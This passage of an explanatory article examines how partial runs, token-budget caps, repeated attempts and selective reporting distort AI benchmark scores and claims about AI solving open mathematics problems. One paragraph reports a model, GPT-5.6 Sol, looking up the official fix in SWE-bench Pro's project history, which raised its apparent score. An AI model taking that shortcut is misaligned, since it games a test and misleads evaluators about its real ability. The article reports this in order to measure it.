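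OpenAI's role in the benchmark made the dispute worse. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3*, OpenAI's involvement became public only when it announced the o3 result. Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* explains that OpenAI commissioned and owns 300 problems. OpenAI has the problems and solutions for all but a holdout set of 50, for which it was to get only the problems.

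A developer that trained on the solutions could score too high even on a complete run. Epoch AI can check for this with the 50-problem holdout set. At a solve rate of 25%, a score on 50 problems has a standard error of about 6 points, so Epoch AI could detect a large advantage but not a small one. The 290 problems in Epoch AI's own test are not this holdout set, although Epoch AI calls them "private".

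Both o3 scores also came from a benchmark with many errors. In June 2026, Epoch AI corrected 135 of the 350 problems and removed another 12, leaving 338, according to its *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*. These changes affected 42% of the problems, so scores from before and after the correction are not directly comparable, even for the same model.

### Gaps disclosed in footnotes

Epoch AI's notes on FrontierMath also describe several runs in which the provider's API failed to return some answers. For the Gemini models, Epoch AI tried each failed task at least 10 more times before marking it wrong. For Grok 4, it wanted results quickly, so it sent the unfinished tasks straight to grading, where they were usually marked wrong. The scores would have changed little if Epoch AI had dropped these tasks instead, as the table shows.

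| Model | Problems | Answers lost | Published score | Score if dropped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (June 2025 preview) | 290 | 21 | 10% | 11% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 290 | 10 | 38% | 39% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 48 (Tier 4) | 3 | 19% | 20% |
| Grok 4 | 48 (Tier 4) | 8 | 2% | 3% |

The small differences do not prove that the published scores are accurate. Grok 4 solved one Tier 4 problem, and its score is so low that excluding eight failures hardly changes it. If it could have solved all eight, it would have scored 19%. That is unlikely, since it solved only one of the other 40, but two more successes would have tripled its score.

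Epoch AI ran DeepSeek-V3.2 through an outside hosting company for data security, but the company's API failed very often. Epoch AI therefore drew 100 problems at random and retried each one until it got an answer. This made the score less precise but avoided selection bias.

A correction can also create a partial run. In January 2026, Epoch AI found faults in two of the 48 private Tier 4 problems. One fault was in the grading, so Epoch AI could regrade existing answers. The other was in the problem itself, so models had to try the corrected version. Epoch AI ran it only on models that had scored above 10% on Tier 4, and two of them, GPT-5.2 Pro and GPT-5.2 at its high setting, solved it. This rule saved money but slightly favored the leading models, because weaker models had no chance to gain the 2.1 points the problem was worth.

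### Why the sizes differ so much

The size of the error depends on the share of tasks missing and on how much the model's score on them differs from its score on the rest. The table gives both for the cases with enough results to estimate them. It also includes GPT-5 thinking's score on the 35 MaterialFigBENCH tasks.

| Case | Tasks missing | Solve rate, tasks run | Solve rate, missing tasks | Error |
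|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Mini, SWE-bench Verified | 3% | 60% | 63% | −0.1 points |
| o3 high, ARC-AGI-1 | 63% | 82% | 48% | +21 points |
| o4-mini high, ARC-AGI-1 | 71% | 89% | 46% | +30 points |
| GPT-5 thinking, MaterialFigBENCH | 74% | 29% | 65% | −27 points |

The errors are tiny when an evaluator leaves out a few tasks for reasons unrelated to the model. They reach 20 or 30 points when most tasks are missing and their difficulty affects whether they are run. Both conditions matter. With only 16 tasks missing, GPT-5 Mini's score would have been only about 1 point too high even if it had done as badly on them, relative to the rest, as o3 did on its missing tasks.

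## What happens when the budget limits each attempt?

Most evaluators set a budget cap, a limit on tokens, money or time after which they stop an attempt. An evaluator can therefore start every task in a benchmark, which counts as 100% coverage, and still stop the longest attempts before the model has finished. Statisticians call such a result a censored observation. The model had not solved the task when it reached the cap, but we don't know whether it would have solved it with a larger budget.

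*Right, Wrong, or Unfinished* (Jiang, Fang and Yu, 2026) gives an example in which a small model, Qwen3-8B, attempted the same competition question several times. In one attempt it gave the correct answer after 1,478 tokens, in another it gave a wrong answer after 3,032, and in a third it was still calculating when it reached the 4,096-token cap. Most benchmarks would score the second and third attempts the same, although only the second gave a wrong answer.

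### Three ways to treat a stopped attempt

The model in the 500-task example solves 60% of the tasks without a token limit. Suppose a token cap on each attempt now stops 30 attempts at easy tasks and 120 at hard ones.

| | Solved before the cap | Failed before the cap | Stopped at the cap | Stopped, but solvable with more tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300 easy tasks | 225 | 45 | 30 | 15 |
| 200 hard tasks | 30 | 50 | 120 | 30 |
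| All 500 tasks | 255 | 95 | 150 | 45 |

Counting the stopped attempts as failures gives a solve rate of 255 out of 500, or 51%. This is the right figure for someone who will use the model with the same limit, but it is 9 points too low as an estimate of what the model can do without the limit.

Excluding the stopped attempts gives 255 out of 350, or 73%, which is 13 points too high because most of the excluded tasks are hard. Jiang and colleagues also point out that the set of finished attempts changes with the budget, so this method's accuracy figures at different caps cover different sets of attempts.

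The third method uses similar attempts that ran for longer to estimate what the stopped attempts would have done. Suppose the evaluator picks 50 of the 150 stopped attempts at random and lets them continue, and 15 succeed. Applying that 30% rate to all 150 adds 45 solved tasks, for a total of 300 out of 500, or 60%. This estimate depends on which 50 attempts were picked and has a standard error of about 1.6 percentage points.

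Jiang and colleagues use competing risks analysis, a more general version of this method. At each token count, they estimate the chances that an attempt still running will finish correctly or incorrectly at that point. An attempt stopped at its cap counts toward these estimates up to the cap. Adding up the chances of finishing correctly, each weighted by the share of attempts still running, gives the solve rate at any budget up to the highest cap. If every attempt has the same cap, simple counting gives these solve rates just as well, and the analysis is mainly useful for predicting results on new questions. Neither method can estimate the solve rate above the highest cap without assuming that the trend continues.

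The reason an attempt stopped also matters. *Proper Scoring Rules for Agentic Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) treats an attempt as censored only if it reached a limit that the evaluator had fixed in advance. Reaching such a limit shows nothing about the attempt except its length. If the attempt stopped because the agent produced output that the scaffold could not read, the stop is itself a kind of failure, and longer attempts at other tasks are a poor guide to what would have happened if the attempt had continued.

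Evaluators can check how much a cap matters by rerunning the affected tasks with a higher one. *Agent in a Bottle* (2026) tests whether agents can build cheap tools that match the performance of the language model they run on. A cap of 5 million tokens stopped 21 of the 60 runs. Originally, 48 runs fell short of the model's performance, and replacing the 21 stopped runs with longer ones reduced that number only to 47. The longer runs also gave the agents a second try, which could only have exaggerated the cap's effect, so the cap does not explain why most runs fell short.

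When one limit is raised, agents can run into another. When *EvidenceAgentBench* (2026), a test of how well agents combine clinical evidence, doubled its cap from 40 messages to 80, it also needed a higher token limit, a longer time limit and more room for the conversation record. An evaluator who raised only the message limit might have seen no improvement and wrongly concluded that the agents had nothing more to gain.

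### How much more models solve with larger budgets

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, studied budget caps in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026). It ran six models on five public benchmarks with caps of 5 million to 30 million tokens per attempt. Each model attempted each task ten times. In five of these attempts, the model received feedback on whether each answer it submitted was correct, and in the other five it did not. AISI also reused earlier results from two cybersecurity tests with even higher caps.

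AISI's research summary *More compute, more capability* reports that raising the budget from 1 million to 10 million tokens improved performance by about 25% on the software tasks in Terminal-Bench and SWE-bench Pro. On Humanity's Last Exam, raising it to 5 million tokens improved performance by about 22%.

McFadyen and colleagues report much smaller gains for the software benchmarks because they measure from the largest budgets that other evaluators typically use, which are already well above 1 million tokens. The table shows these gains averaged over models. Its last column gives the share of attempts that the new cap still stopped, counting only those in which the model learned whether its answers were correct.

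| Benchmark | Tasks | Typical budget (upper end) | New cap | Gain | Stopped at the new cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench | 86 | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 points | 13.2% |
| SWE-bench Pro | 100 | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 points | 0.3% |
| FrontierMath | 12 | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 points | 5.0% |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 100 | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 points | 4.2% |
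| HealthBench | 100 | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 points | 0.5% |

The last column shows the most that an even higher cap could add under the same rules. On SWE-bench Pro, a higher cap could change the result of only 0.3% of attempts. On Terminal-Bench, the models solved the task in 65.8% of attempts and the cap stopped another 13.2%, so the solve rate without a cap could be anywhere from 66% to 79%. Most of the other unsuccessful attempts ended because the model kept submitting essentially the same answer, which the scaffold treated as a sign that the model had nothing new to try.

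These runs are also partial, with at most 100 tasks from each benchmark. Comparing budgets on the same tasks is fair, but the solve rates are not comparable with published ones. The FrontierMath result is especially uncertain because it uses only 12 tasks. Each task accounts for about 8 percentage points, so the average gain is equivalent to solving between one and two more tasks.

Some of the gain comes from extra guesses rather than longer work. Models could submit up to 999 answers per attempt, and one correct answer was enough to count the attempt as solved. On Humanity's Last Exam, allowing more than one answer raised the solve rate by 9 points when the model got no feedback and by 25 points when it was told which answers were wrong. When McFadyen and colleagues counted only the first or last answer in the attempts without feedback, solve rates fell on most of the benchmarks.

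Readers often cannot tell what budget was used for a published score. McFadyen and colleagues examined 61 sources that reported results on these benchmarks, including developers' announcements and leaderboards, and 42 did not state a token limit.

### Why caps affect long tasks most

For 211 software tasks and 78 cybersecurity tasks, AISI compared the time a skilled person needs with the fewest tokens any agent had used to solve the task. Token use rises roughly as human time to a power between 0.7 and 1.0, so a task that takes a person ten times as long needs about five to ten times as many tokens. A fixed token cap is therefore most likely to cut off attempts at the tasks that take people longest.

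AISI also offers the rule of thumb that a one-minute task takes thousands of tokens, a one-hour task millions and a week of work billions. These figures are rough, since they rise faster than the fitted curve, under which a one-hour task needs at most 60 times as many tokens as a one-minute task. The curve itself may understate what long tasks need, because it includes only tasks that some agent solved and so leaves out any that needed more tokens than the cap allowed.

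Caps also affect estimates of how long a task AI can handle. A model's 80% time horizon is the task length, measured by how long a skilled person takes, at which the model succeeds 80% of the time. On AISI's short cybersecurity tasks, the best models' estimated horizon rises from about 2 hours with 2.5 million tokens to about 14 hours with 50 million. This is a sevenfold increase, but the fitted curve implies that 20 times the budget would have raised the horizon at least 20-fold if tokens were the only obstacle. The models must therefore also fail long tasks for other reasons.

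Newer models gain more from large budgets, so the cap also changes how fast progress appears to be. For models released over the past year, AISI's estimated trend in time horizons is about 60% steeper with a budget of 50 million tokens than with 2.5 million. AISI had earlier estimated, using the lower cap, that horizons were doubling every 4.7 months. A trend 60% steeper would shorten the doubling time to about 2.9 months. The estimates cover only cybersecurity tasks, and the effect may be larger or smaller in other domains.

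A low cap can still be useful for comparing models. In a review of capability metrics, METR, an organization that measures what AI agents can do, notes that with a higher budget every model may solve nearly everything, leaving no difference to measure. When scores keep rising with the budget, METR recommends a measure that takes spending into account.

### When more reasoning does not help

Results from HAL, the agent leaderboard run by Kapoor and Stroebl, seem to contradict AISI's. In 21 of HAL's 36 comparisons, a higher reasoning setting gave equal or lower accuracy. The abstract's phrase "reducing accuracy in the majority of runs" is too strong because the 21 include ties. Even if all 21 were decreases, a split at least this unfavorable would occur by chance about a fifth of the time if the setting made no difference. The comparisons show that more reasoning did not reliably help these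 agents, but they are weak evidence that it lowered accuracy.

The two studies also changed different things. HAL raised the reasoning setting, which makes a model think more at each step. For Anthropic's models, the high setting allowed only 4,096 reasoning tokens. McFadyen and colleagues kept reasoning high, with up to 16,000 tokens per model call, and varied how long the whole attempt could run. An agent can waste tokens by overthinking an easy step and still benefit from time to test its work and fix mistakes.

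Under AISI's scoring, the solve rate also cannot fall as the budget grows, because once a model has submitted a correct answer, the attempt counts as solved at every larger budget. HAL compared separate attempts at two settings, so the higher setting could do worse by chance or because the model abandoned a correct answer. METR warns that results from one long attempt and from separate attempts with different budgets are comparable only if the agent does not plan its work around the budget it expects.

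HAL's comparisons used models from 2025, and some newer models gain much more from extra reasoning. In *CoworkerBench* (2026), which tests agents as coworkers in an organization, moving from the low reasoning setting to the highest raised the solve rate by 26.3 points for Claude Opus 5.5 and 13.5 points for GPT-6.2 Astra.

But higher scores do not always mean better problem solving. Sun and colleagues found that the SWE-bench Pro software came with a project history that could contain the official fix. GPT-5.6 Sol looked up this fix on 15.9% of tasks at its low reasoning setting and 75.0% at "xhigh". When the researchers removed the history and restricted internet access, the model's solve rate at "xhigh" fell from 77.3% to 59.1%. Some of the apparent benefit of extra reasoning therefore came from looking up the fix.

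On HealthBench, in which models respond to medical conversations, all six models AISI tested stopped improving within the usual 16,000 tokens. AISI suggests that extra tokens help most when an agent can check its own work, for example by running code. Models had no such check on HealthBench, and they sometimes replaced a good answer with a worse one. But this explanation is incomplete, because models still gained about 8 points from extra tokens on Humanity's Last Exam without tools or feedback.

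Raising the cap also doesn't help an agent that stops early. PostTrainBench gives agents ten hours to improve a small language model. joelbkr reports in *Many Benchmarks Scores Would Appear Much Higher* that several models stopped after two to four hours on average, although longer runs tended to do better. Such agents need a scaffold that prompts them to keep working, as AISI's did by inviting another answer after each submission.

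### More tasks or more attempts

An evaluator with a fixed budget must also decide how many times to run each task. Some of the random error in a score comes from which tasks are in the run, and some comes from luck on each attempt. Miller gives the formula for *n* tasks with *K* attempts each:

variance of the score = (*V* + *W*/*K*)/*n*

*V* is the variance between tasks, which is large if the model nearly always solves some tasks and nearly always fails others. *W* is the average variance within a task, which is large if the model often succeeds on one attempt and fails on the next. The standard error is the square root of the result.

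If the evaluator can afford *B* attempts in total, then *n* = *B*/*K*, and the variance is (*KV* + *W*)/*B*. This is smallest when *K* is 1, so running new tasks always reduces random error more than repeating old ones, if both cost the same. The table shows the effect for 500 attempts on a 500-task benchmark, using Miller's example in which difficulty is spread evenly (*V* = 1/12 and *W* = 1/6).

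| Tasks run | Attempts per task | Standard error for the full score | Standard error for an unlimited supply of similar tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 1 | 1.8 points | 2.2 points |
| 250 | 2 | 2.2 points | 2.6 points |
| 100 | 5 | 3.2 points | 3.4 points |
| 50 | 10 | 4.3 points | 4.5 points |

The full score here is the model's average chance of success over the 500 tasks. Even a complete run has some error, because the model could succeed on different tasks if the evaluator ran it again. After running every task once, the evaluator can reduce this error only by repeating tasks. Milletarì and Kundu (2026) note in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* that enough repeats can make the error as small as the evaluator likes when estimating performance on the benchmark itself, but not on a wider set of tasks. They add that more attempts cannot correct an unrepresentative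 mix of tasks.

Repeated attempts make more sense when adding a task is expensive, for example because someone has to write it or build the software it runs on. If setting up a new task costs *c* times as much as running one attempt, the best number of attempts per task is about √(*cW*/*V*). In Miller's example, setting up a task costs eight times as much as one attempt, and the best number of attempts is four.

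Some agents' scores vary widely between runs of the same setup. *Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (2026) ran agents repeatedly on four research tasks, varying the model, budget and other settings. Among genuine attempts, 53.9% of the variance in scores came from differences between repeated runs of the same setup, and 46.1% came from differences between setups. A single attempt per setup would often have ranked the setups in the wrong order.

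An evaluator can repeat some tasks more often than others. *JustRUA* (2026), a study of agents that control robots, keeps all 42 of its tasks but runs the 23 most unpredictable ones four times each and the other 19 once. These 111 attempts gave a more stable overall score than 126 attempts spread evenly. Each task has the same weight in the score, no matter how many times it is run.

*Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) analyzed 22 agent benchmarks and rated the reliability of their rankings on a scale from 0 to 1. Rankings of specific model-scaffold combinations scored at least 0.935, but rankings of the models alone scored between 0.148 and 0.841. An evaluator who wants to know which model is better may therefore learn more by trying a second scaffold than by running more tasks or repeats with the first.

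### Stopping when the estimate is precise enough

Evaluators usually fix the number of attempts in advance, before they know which results will be uncertain. AISI's free software tool optstop decides during the run instead. Pilditch (2026), in *Knowing When to Stop*, describes how it works for a group of tasks run on one model:

1. The evaluator sets a maximum number of attempts per task, puts the tasks in random order and chooses how precise the result should be.
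2. As results come in, optstop calculates a credible interval for each task's success rate and another for the group's average. A credible interval is a range that, given the data and the statistical model, contains the true value with a stated probability, here 97%.
3. It stops repeating a task when that task's interval is narrow enough, and stops the whole group when the group's interval is. In Pilditch's tests the target was a width of 5 percentage points.
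4. It also stops if recent results have barely narrowed the interval, since further attempts would add little.
5. If neither rule applies, the run continues to its planned end.

Stopping early is riskiest when a model almost always fails. After 100 failures in a row, the true success rate could still plausibly be as high as 3%, and in a safety test even one success may matter. So when the estimated success rate is below 1%, optstop multiplies the width of the interval by five before comparing it with the target. A 5-point target then requires an interval 1 point wide.

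Pilditch tested optstop in nine settings, covering three types of scoring and low, medium and high performance. Each setting had about 200 tasks and ten planned attempts per task. Pilditch completed every run, then checked where optstop would have stopped it. Stopping there would have saved between 57% and 97% of the attempts and changed the score by 0.6 points on average and 2.2 points at most. The safeguard for rare successes, which Pilditch tested separately, did not affect these results because even the weakest model succeeded about 5% of the time.

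The savings depend heavily on how many attempts were planned. Ten per task is generous, and AISI's *Optimal stopping* acknowledges that planning fewer would leave less to save. Savings were 59% to 84% on tests with pass or fail results, which include most of the benchmarks for agents, and higher on tests with finely graded scores.

A stopped run may also be less precise than its target. For a model that solves about half its tasks, a 97% interval 5 percentage points wide needs roughly 1,900 pass-or-fail attempts, even if all tasks are equally hard. The corresponding test stopped after at most 820 attempts, so the fourth step probably ended it. In a separate simulation, intervals meant to contain the true value 94% of the time did so only about 80% of the time.

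The optstop tool keeps every task eligible, unlike methods that choose a small subset in advance, so it does not need earlier results to identify informative tasks. Some tasks may still never run. In one setting, the tool would have stopped after 54 attempts, covering at most 54 of the 200 tasks. Because the tasks in such a partial run are selected at random, the result has random error but little selection bias.

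That holds only if the evaluator lets every started attempt finish or reach its cap, since stopping sooner would leave out slow tasks. The cap still matters because optstop cannot distinguish a model that has failed from one that ran out of tokens. With a low cap, it will stop early with a precise estimate of the solve rate within that cap.

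## What does a list of solved open problems say about the solve rate?

A partial run normally includes some failures, but when companies or researchers announce that AI has solved open problems in mathematics, they often leave out the problems the model tried and failed to solve. Every model therefore scores 100% on the published problems, whereas its solve rate on all the problems it attempted could be anything above zero. For example, ten published solutions could come from ten attempted problems or from 10,000.

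The survey *The Gold Rush in AI4Math* (2026) tabulates only fully resolved research problems that AI helped to solve. The table shows how old the problems were and which systems solved them, but it can't show how often AI succeeds because it leaves out unsuccessful attempts.

In *Mathematics in the age of AI*, an essay based on his lecture at the 2026 International Congress of Mathematicians, Terence Tao (2026) writes that most of the public evidence does not come from controlled conditions. Developers announce successes but not failures, and they often leave out how many attempts they made, how much computing they used, how much people helped, and how close the solution was to published work. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) calls announced solutions "a numerator without a denominator" and adds that nobody systematically compares different models on the same problems.

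Two of OpenAI's announcements illustrate the criticism. In May 2026, one of its models disproved the unit distance conjecture, which the mathematician Paul Erdős posed in 1946. According to eWeek's *OpenAI’s Model Solves 80-Year-Old Math Problem*, OpenAI said it had tested the model on "a collection of Erdős problems", which doesn't specify how many. In August, OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* presented "a selection of ten results". The programmer Simon Willison (2026) put the cost at less than $2,000 per solution and noted that OpenAI had not said how many other problems it had spent that much on without solving.

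### What one proof establishes

One correct solution is enough to show that AI can solve an important open problem, no matter how many others it fails to solve. Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* describes results such as the unit distance disproof as "an existence proof" that AI can make highly significant contributions to research mathematics.

Thomas Bloom, who runs a website that collects Erdős's problems, has criticized using it as a benchmark. Many of the problems AI solved there were obscure, and their solutions were simple variations on known techniques. But Adamczewski and Bloom treat three of the solutions, including the unit distance disproof, as a turning point, because those problems were famous and many mathematicians had worked on them.

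The other details on Tao's list affect which capability a proof demonstrates. If mathematicians guided the model, the proof shows what they and the model can do together. If the solution was already in an old paper, the proof shows that the model can search the literature or remember it. A single proof doesn't show how often the model would succeed on similar problems, or at what cost.

### What OpenAI disclosed in October 2026

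On October 6, 2026, OpenAI released 722 papers on 372 open problems. This time it also disclosed how many problems it had given the model, which makes it possible to calculate a solve rate. TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026) puts the total at about 4,000.

The solve rate depends on what counts as solved. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that 63% of the 372 problems have full solutions and another 27% have solutions for special cases. For 42%, OpenAI supplied a complete proof in Lean, a language for proofs that a computer can check.

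| What counts as a success | Problems | Share of about 4,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Any published result | 372 | 9% |
| A full solution | About 234 | 6% |
| A complete proof in Lean | About 156 | 4% |

These rates are much more informative than a bare list, but Leech and colleagues and TechSpot give only the approximate total, not the names of the failed problems. Without those names, nobody can run another model on the same set or see which kinds of problem the model failed. OpenAI released prompts for only ten of the results.

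The effort behind each result also varied. Dent (2026) reports in *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* that most results came from a single prompt to a single agent. But a major result on the zeros of the Riemann zeta function did not come from the standard procedure, and Leech and colleagues infer that it took far more computing.

Leech and colleagues very roughly estimate that the computing for an average result cost $100 to $1,000. If each failed problem cost as much as a solved one, OpenAI spent about 11 times that, or $1,100 to $11,000, for every problem on which it published a result.

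They also compare the 9% with a 45% rate from an earlier OpenAI announcement. The two sets of problems may have differed in difficulty, so the drop does not show that the model got worse. The rate varies with the problems even within the October release. The results cover 90 of the top 500 problems in mathematics, as ranked by an AI, so the model succeeded on at least 18% of those it tried. Prominent problems may have been no harder for the model than obscure ones, or OpenAI may have left out some of its minor results.

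### FrontierMath Erdős

The surest way to get a denominator is to fix the list of problems before any model tries them. Adamczewski, of Epoch AI, and Bloom did this with FrontierMath Erdős. Bloom chose 68 conjectures from the 652 problems still open on the website, looking for the most difficult and interesting ones. A human who settled any of them could expect to publish the result in a leading journal.

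The model has to prove or disprove each conjecture in Lean. A separate program checks that the proof is valid and that it proves exactly the stated conjecture. Each model gets one attempt per problem, with a budget cap of $300 and 72 hours of working time. It works without human help or internet access, but it has calculation tools and an offline library of 476,000 mathematics papers.

Adamczewski and Bloom tested five models. A pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68 problems, or 3%. The other four, Claude Fable 5, Claude Fable 5.1, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, solved none.

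The two successful attempts cost $218 and $247. The whole run cost roughly $20,000, or about $10,000 per solution including failed attempts. Reporting only the successful attempts would give an accurate cost for them of about $230 each, but that figure is over 40 times too low as an estimate of the next solution's cost.

GPT-6 Astra solved two problems and the other models solved none, which alone would be weak evidence that it is better. But it solved both again in every later attempt, five more times for one and three more for the other, so those successes were not luck. The other models had only one try at each.

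Many people had already tried AI on the problems on Bloom's website, and the benchmark excluded the ones AI had solved, such as the unit distance conjecture. The 3% is therefore the solve rate on the hard problems that remained, not the share of all Erdős's problems that AI can solve. The score may also understate mathematical ability, because a model can find a correct argument but fail to write it in Lean, especially if the argument relies on known results that Lean's library lacks.

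Some of the problems are also related. Seven concern Sidon sets, which are sets of numbers in which every pair has a different sum. Bloom thinks one insight is unlikely to settle all seven, but if it did, a score of 3% would rise to 13%.

### Correcting a wrong price

OpenAI had not published a price for GPT-6 Astra when Adamczewski and Bloom ran it, so their software calculated costs using the token prices of GPT-5.6 Sol. The real prices were about twice as high. Attempts that stopped at a nominal $300 had actually cost $545 to $572, which gave GPT-6 Astra a larger budget than the rules allowed.

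Adamczewski and Bloom recalculated the cost of every attempt from its token counts and kept only the solutions that cost $300 or less at the real prices. This removed one solution, the model's $405 disproof of problem 1 on Bloom's website. Without the correction, the score would have been three out of 68, or 4%.

The correction works because an attempt that fails with a large budget also produced no solution in its first $300 of spending.

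One flaw remains. The model could check its remaining budget, and after it had really spent $300, the software told it that it still had about $140 left. It might have worked differently if it had known the true figure. Adamczewski and Bloom accepted this because the alternative was to discard the run. (The $20,000 corresponds to 68 attempts with a true $300 cap. At the real prices, the run as it happened must have used about $37,000.)

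### Why five out of 68 is not a score

Adamczewski and Bloom also gave GPT-6 Astra extra attempts, with larger budgets and different agent setups. It solved five of the 68 problems at least once across all attempts, including the original run.

| Problem | Attempts that succeeded | Cheapest solution |
|---|---|---|
| #74 (coloring of infinite graphs) | 6 of 6 | $47 |
| #126 (prime factors of sums) | 4 of 4 | $154 |
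| #1 (sets with distinct subset sums) | 2 of 4 | $405 |
| #548 (trees inside graphs) | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| #571 (graphs that avoid a smaller graph) | 1 of 3 | $617 |

Adamczewski and Bloom say that these results "should not be read as a benchmark score". The attempts followed no common rule. Some problems got more attempts than others, the budgets varied, and the other four models got no extra attempts. Readers who compare five out of 68 with the other models' zero are comparing a model that had many tries with models that had one.

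Counting the five solved problems also overstates how often a single attempt would succeed. The average success rate per problem across all 68 is about 4.7%, compared with the 7.4% of problems solved at least once. The 4.7% is itself rough because it mixes different budgets.

The extra attempts show that spending more produces more solutions, since none of the three additional problems was solved for under $300. But the returns were low. All the attempts together cost over $220,000, or about $44,000 per solved problem. Of the 63 problems that remained unsolved, 56 had two to five completed attempts each, 172 in total. Adamczewski and Bloom published the extra solutions because they matter to mathematics regardless of how the model found them.

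### How the choice of problems changes the rate

Adamczewski and Bloom describe an earlier study in which Tsoukalas and colleagues (2026) ran a proof-search agent on all 353 statements about Erdős problems that volunteers and others had written in Lean for a public collection. The agent resolved nine, or 2.5%. This is a real solve rate because the agent tried every statement and Tsoukalas and colleagues reported the total.

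The 2.5% measures something different from GPT-6 Astra's 3%, although the two figures are close. Nobody had selected the 353 statements for difficulty or interest, and many were parts or variants of the same problem. The nine resolved statements belong to seven problems. Adamczewski and Bloom consider four of those problems unambiguously solved, and two remain open because the agent settled only a part or a variant. The rate per problem could therefore differ a lot from the rate per statement.

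In a solve rate, both the number of problems solved and the number of open problems attempted can be unclear. *From Solvers to Research* (2026) discusses a project that screened 700 conjectures listed as open in Bloom's database and reported 13 successes. It warns that 13 out of 700 is not a rate of successful proofs. The 13 include solutions that the AI found in existing papers as well as new ones, and nobody had independently checked that all 700 were still open.

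First Proof, a project by academic mathematicians, avoids that uncertainty by using problems that its contributors have solved but not published. For the second round, *First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) tested four AI systems on ten problems, each with a human proof of at most eight pages. Thirty expert referees graded the systems' 39 solutions. For seven of the ten problems, at least one system's solution passed, meaning it needed minor revisions at most.

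These problems are easier than open problems in one respect, because each has a short known proof, while an open problem may need a much longer proof or have none. Abouzaid and colleagues also made the set harder by screening candidate problems with several models for up to 30 minutes. Those models solved none of the final ten, and the team dropped two other problems because the models reduced them to published results or found a reference that nearly solved them. This screening may have favored ChatGPT 5.5 Pro, which was one of the four tested systems but was not used for the screening.

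The table compares these rates.

| Study | Problems | Attempts | Solved | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adamczewski and Bloom | 68 hard open conjectures | One by GPT-6 Astra, capped at $300 | 2 | 3% |
| Tsoukalas and colleagues | 353 statements already in Lean | A proof-search agent | 9 | 2.5% |
| OpenAI, October 2026 | About 4,000 open problems | Mostly one prompt per result | 372, some only in part | 9% |
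| Abouzaid and colleagues | 10 solved but unpublished problems | One by each of four systems | 7 | 70% |

The solve rates range from 2.5% to 70% mostly because the problems and counting rules differ, so they can't show which system is best. The 70% is based on only ten problems, each worth ten percentage points.

Developers can report on a fixed set of problems too. In the first round of First Proof, organizers published ten problems and let anyone try them. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) says the company ran an internal model on all ten and shared its proof attempts, so readers know how many problems the model tried.

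### What a union score shows

The 70% for First Proof is a union score, meaning a problem counts as solved if any of the four systems solved it. The average solve rate per system could therefore be anywhere from 18%, if only one system solved each of the seven problems, to 70%, if all four solved the same seven. Abouzaid and colleagues publish every verdict, so readers can work out each system's rate.

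In October 2025, Epoch AI calculated a much larger union for the original FrontierMath, pooling 127 runs by many models. Together, the runs solved 165 of the 290 problems (57%), while the best single run solved 29%. For someone who wants to use a model on similar problems, the relevant figure is 29%, because the 57% includes every problem that any model answered correctly even once.

This interpretation holds only if guessing almost never works. FrontierMath answers are usually large numbers or complicated expressions, so a lucky guess is very unlikely. On a four-option multiple-choice test, by contrast, 20 random guesses per question would give a union score of over 99%.

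Each additional run tends to add less to a union score. A second run of GPT-5 raised its union score by 5.4 points, but doubling the number of runs from 16 to 32 added only 1.5. Epoch AI estimated that GPT-5 would level off below 50% and that all the models together would level off below 70%. Different models also tended to solve the same problems. Epoch AI sorted the runs into six groups, and 140 of the 165 solved problems had solutions in at least two of them. The main exception was ChatGPT Agent, which solved 14 problems that no other model did, probably because it alone could search the web.

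A union can also help readers interpret later progress. A new model that scores 57% in one run by solving the same 165 problems is more reliable than earlier models, whereas one that solves many problems no model had solved before can do something new.

Fowler, Smith and colleagues (2026), in *The Capability Frontier*, ran 21 models ten times on each task in 16 benchmarks to examine what an ideal choice among models would achieve. On average, the best single model for each benchmark solved 82.4% of the tasks. Choosing the best model for each task in advance would raise this to 88.8%, and counting a task as solved if any model solved it in any of its ten attempts would raise it to 95.2%.

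The paper's subtitle, "Benchmarks miss 82% of model performance", is misleading about these gains. The 82% is the share of errors that the ideal choice removes, averaged over the benchmarks. The solve rate rises by about 13 percentage points.

Fowler and colleagues also correct for a bias in choosing the best model for each task. Suppose two models each have a 50% chance of solving a task, and each tries it once. At least one will succeed 75% of the time, so an evaluator who credits the better result to the choice of model would report 75%. But no choice made in advance could do better than 50%. With ten attempts per model, this bias averaged 0.6 points and reached 4.5 points on BigCodeBench.

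The 95.2% figure depends on a perfect judge that picks out the correct answer for free. In many fields no such judge exists, so a user who received 210 different answers would not know which to trust. Reaching 95.2% also takes a lot of computing. On Terminal-Bench, the solve rate rises from 40.8% to 74.2%, but the cost per task rises from $2.61 to $122.89.

Formal mathematics comes closer to the ideal because a computer can check a Lean proof reliably and cheaply. A mathematician can make many attempts and keep the one that passes, so a union score is a reasonable guide to what that approach can achieve. The mathematician still has to pay for the failed attempts.

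## Can a small, well-chosen subset predict the full score?

A random draw of 100 tasks often misses the full score by several points. An evaluator may be able to do better with the same number of tasks if earlier models have already run the whole benchmark, because their results show which tasks are hard and which ones models tend to solve or fail together. Bowyer, Locatelli and Cao (2026), in *Efficient Benchmarking Is Just Feature Selection and Multiple Regression*, describe the usual method as two steps:

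1. The evaluator uses the earlier models' results on every task to choose a small subset.
2. From the same results, the evaluator works out a formula that converts a model's results on the subset into an estimate of its full score. The new model then runs only the subset.

Predicting the full score from a small, well-chosen subset works well for a new model that resembles the earlier ones. For a model much stronger than all of them, most versions of this method do worse than simply averaging the model's scores on a random sample of questions. Such models are usually the most expensive to test.

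### Anchor points

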